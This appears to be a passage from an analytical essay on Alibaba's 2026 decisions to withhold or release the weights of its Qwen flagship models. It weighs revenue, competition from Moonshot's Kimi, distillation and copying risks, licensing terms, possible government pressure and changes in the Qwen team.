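| Billions of yuan | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
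|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the cloud and chip unit | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Revenue from AI-related products | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Revenue of the unit that develops the models | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Capital spending | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow | −44.7 | −34.5 |

The figures for the later quarter come from two Chinese news reports, 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026) and 陈's *阿里最新财报* (2026).

Alibaba's AI-related revenue is growing quickly, but it includes income from renting out computing power as well as from models. Annual recurring revenue from the company's model and application services is a closer measure of model income. According to Alibaba Cloud, chief executive Eddie Wu expected that figure to pass 10 billion yuan in the June quarter. This is about 2.5 billion yuan a quarter, or 5% of the cloud and chip unit's revenue, and Max-Preview can have earned only part of it.

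The more serious objection is that closed weights protect a price only if customers can't get something as good elsewhere. In April they could get Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, which cost less than Max-Preview and was about level with it on the two benchmarks that both companies reported. Alibaba may also have been short of capacity. A commenter in the Hacker News thread said they had tried for a week to buy a subscription that included Plus, but it was always out of stock. If this was common, some customers couldn't buy Plus from Alibaba, and closed weights kept them from getting it through another host.

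### Winning developers with small models

Free small models can lead to paid use of large ones. theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, argues that Alibaba's range lets developers move from small local models to large hosted systems without leaving the Qwen family. For example, a start-up might build a coding assistant on the 27B model and adjust its prompts to suit that model. If some tasks prove too hard, a hosted Qwen model is an obvious one to try next.

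Alibaba can also earn money from customers who never use its API, such as a company that rents graphics cards from Alibaba Cloud to run the 27B model. This rental income doesn't depend on whether a model is open. Alibaba has said that its cloud revenue is growing mainly because of AI-related products.

The open models have spread widely. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported more than 3 billion downloads "in the past six months". Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, attributed that number to an August report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The time period and the source are both probably wrong, because China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that the 3 billion is a cumulative total across all platforms.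 Hugging Face itself counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

Download counts don't show how many people use a model, however. If a team's software sets up ten new test machines a day and downloads the model to each, it adds 3,650 downloads a year, while a hosting company might download it once and serve 10,000 customers. Neither pays Alibaba to use an Apache-licensed model unless it runs the model on servers rented from Alibaba.

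Most downloads are also of models far smaller than Qwen3.6. Models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, so neither open Qwen3.6 model was. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, found that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in downloads by August 2025, before Qwen3.6 was released.

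The number of modified versions is better evidence than downloads that developers build on Qwen, because someone has to make and publish each one. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day, compared with 82,506 derived from Google's models. Qwen has less than twice as many derived models as Google, but almost five times as many downloads this year. The count of derived models still includes many copies that people only compressed to fit smaller computers.

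These figures don't show how many developers became Alibaba customers. The start-up in the example could just as easily try a hosted model from Moonshot or OpenAI, since Alibaba's API uses the same request format as many others. Small open models probably help Alibaba find customers, but how much they help is unknown.

### Few people can run a very large model

Alibaba may also gain less goodwill from releasing a flagship than from releasing a small model, because few people have the hardware to run a flagship. The 27B model can run on a laptop, but the 397B model that Alibaba opened in February needs a large server. Very small models are popular on Hugging Face, which fits this explanation.

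But developers can also use a huge open model through hosting companies, and Chinese laboratories evidently saw some value in releasing such models. According to China Daily, the largest open model from a Chinese laboratory in each month of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters.

Publishing a trained model's files costs little, so limited demand also isn't a reason to withhold them. Alibaba must therefore have expected some loss from releasing the models it withheld, such as customers moving to cheaper hosts. Hardware better explains why Alibaba chose small sizes for its open models than why it kept the large ones closed.

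### Protection against copying

A rival with the weights of a strong model can continue training from them instead of starting from scratch. It can also study the model's design and use the model to train a smaller one, and the original developer has no way of noticing any of this. When training the smaller model, the rival can see the probability the large model gave to every alternative for each word it wrote, which is more informative than the finished text.

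Closed weights prevent this, but rivals can still send a hosted model many questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The provider can block suspicious accounts, though it may not catch them all. In 2026 the American government accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a closed model from Anthropic, to develop Kimi K3. Chinese officials called the accusation "entirely unfounded", according to The American Bazaar's *Alibaba plans revenue sharing for major users of Qwen AI model* (2026). If the accusation is true, keeping Fable's weights secret did not stop a competitor from learning a great deal from the model.

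Little evidence suggests that Alibaba withheld models mainly to prevent copying. In August it published the weights of a much stronger flagship and of a model that previewed its next architecture. A company determined to hide its methods would have been very unlikely to release either.

Hosting a model may also help Alibaba improve it. Alibaba writes in its annual report that many advances will come from "data feedback loops generated in real customer usage scenarios". The operator of a hosted service can see where an agent gets stuck or which answers users reject, but Alibaba doesn't get this data from a model running on someone else's private server. Alibaba can still collect such feedback from its own apps if the weights are public, so this is at most a minor reason to withhold them.

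### Kimi K3 and the opening of Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max a few weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If revenue had been the only consideration, Alibaba would have kept Qwen3.8-Max closed as well. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents the release as Alibaba's answer to Moonshot. Lv similarly writes that Alibaba changed course after other Chinese companies won market share with cheap open models.

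Competition could plausibly push Alibaba to open its flagship. Once any cloud company can host a strong model like Moonshot's Kimi, it is much harder to charge a high price for a closed model of similar quality. Developers may also start to build their tools around Kimi, which would threaten the lead that Qwen's smaller models had given Alibaba. Opening the flagship would then sacrifice less revenue and may win some of those developers back.

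The evidence for this is mostly timing, and Alibaba hasn't confirmed it. MiniMax, another Chinese company, announced an open model the same week as Alibaba, so the pressure may not have come from Moonshot alone.

Moonshot had also shown that a company could publish weights and still charge for them. According to The American Bazaar, businesses that earn more than $20 million a year from reselling Kimi K3 need a paid agreement, and Moonshot can ask for up to 30% of the revenue. Alibaba followed with the revenue limits in its licence for Qwen3.8-Max.

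Those limits are the best evidence for the revenue explanation, even though they came with an open model, because they mainly affect companies that could compete with Alibaba Cloud. TechNode says the revenue-sharing plan extends Alibaba's charges to deployments outside its own cloud, where most use of its open models had been free.

Hosts may have their own reasons to pay. Paddy Srinivasan, chief executive of the cloud company DigitalOcean, told Reuters that such payments buy help with running a model efficiently and early access to the next version. But the arrangement is hard to enforce, because Alibaba has to rely on hosts to report what they earn, whereas it can count every token on its own servers.

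Releasing the flagship's weights doesn't seem to have hurt Alibaba's sales. Revenue from AI-related products rose 45% from the June quarter to the September quarter. But the weights were public for only the last seven weeks of the September quarter, and much of the growth may have come from customers renting computing power for other purposes.

In November Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, although it still faced strong competition from Moonshot. Stan reports that Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. According to PyTorchKR, Qwen4-Max came first on four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published. This time Alibaba competed on price, charging 25% less for input than it had for Qwen3.8-Max and 70% less for cached input.

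Rivalry with Moonshot therefore doesn't always lead Alibaba to open its best model. One possible reason is the design. Qwen3.8-Max enlarged an architecture Alibaba had already published, while Qwen4-Max has a new one that uses fewer tokens for the same work. Alibaba may have had less to lose in August, when it was about to replace the old design. The August licence may also have earned less than Alibaba hoped. Both explanations fit the dates, but neither has direct evidence.

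### Pressure from Beijing

Much less evidence supports the speculation that the Chinese government influenced these decisions. The government could have reasons to favour either course, because open models spread Chinese technology abroad and closed ones keep advanced technology from foreign rivals.

Coverage in the state-run Global Times has clearly favoured open models. In Zhang's article on Qwen's downloads, Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese institute for AI strategy, praises them for helping to narrow the digital divide. But favourable coverage after a release isn't evidence that officials ordered the release.

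The pattern of releases also makes a simple government instruction an unlikely explanation. Between April and November, Alibaba switched from closed flagships to an open one and back, while Moonshot was already releasing open models in April. If Beijing had a rule about flagship weights, it either changed the rule twice in seven months or applied it to only some companies. It is possible that Beijing informally advised Alibaba alone, but there is no evidence of this in the company's filings or announcements cited here.

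### Changes in the Qwen team

Several senior members of the Qwen team resigned in early 2026, including Junyang Lin, who had led development of Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.5. Some observers worried that Alibaba would move away from research and open models, and the company responded that it would continue its open-source work. Weeks later it released Plus and Max-Preview without their weights. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* mentions the departures alongside the closed models and the new charge for Qwen Code.

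Lin's departure can't explain the closed Max line, because Alibaba also kept Qwen3-Max closed while he led the work. It might help explain why Plus was open in February and closed in April, or why the largest open model became so much smaller. But after he left, Alibaba opened its largest model ever, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the new leaders opposed open weights.

A reorganisation may have mattered more. During the June quarter Alibaba moved its model laboratories out of a category called "All others" and combined them with the Qwen consumer app and QwenWork, an office agent, in a unit that reports its own revenue and losses. People who run such a unit have more reason to ask what each model will earn, although they still released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max.

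### The argument over closed flagships

Researchers have good reasons to object to closed flagships. They can't inspect a hosted model's weights to find out why it made a mistake, and they depend on its owner to keep it running. For example, they can probably no longer repeat experiments on Max-Preview.

Developers' complaints are more about fairness and dependence. In the discussion of Alibaba Cloud's announcement, one commenter described a familiar strategy of giving things away to become known and then making everything proprietary. The commenter also feared that ordinary people would lose control over their own computing if nobody released weights any more. Another complained that Chinese providers were closing their models and raising prices at the same time. People who had written tools for Qwen or published improved versions had helped make it popular, but in April they couldn't download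 the best model in the family.

Not all users minded that Alibaba withheld some models. One developer who ran Qwen models on his own graphics cards thought the open ones were those that "actually matter", and expected them to make the hosted models unnecessary for most work.

The case for keeping the flagship closed is that customers who rent it help pay to train the 27B model that others download. The unit that develops Alibaba's models had an adjusted operating loss of 13.9 billion yuan in the June quarter, on revenue of 3.3 billion. If other companies could host every model without paying Alibaba, it would have less reason to train the next one, and developers might lose the small models too.

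The accounts give that argument only partial support. The unit's revenue covered about a fifth of its costs, so its customers were not paying for its open models, or even for the closed ones. The comparison of revenue with costs is rough, because the unit also pays for consumer apps and Alibaba may count some API fees as cloud revenue. Alibaba's shopping businesses, which made an adjusted profit of 39.7 billion yuan in the same quarter, could absorb the loss. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that the shopping businesses won't subsidise AI indefinitely, and that Alibaba has to establish a paying business before the subsidy ends.

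*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* takes a position between the two. It calls the closed flagships regrettable, supports the release of the smaller open models, and urges AI companies to find new ways to earn money from open weights. Three months later, Alibaba tried one such way with the licence for Qwen3.8-Max, but it did not do so again with Qwen4-Max.
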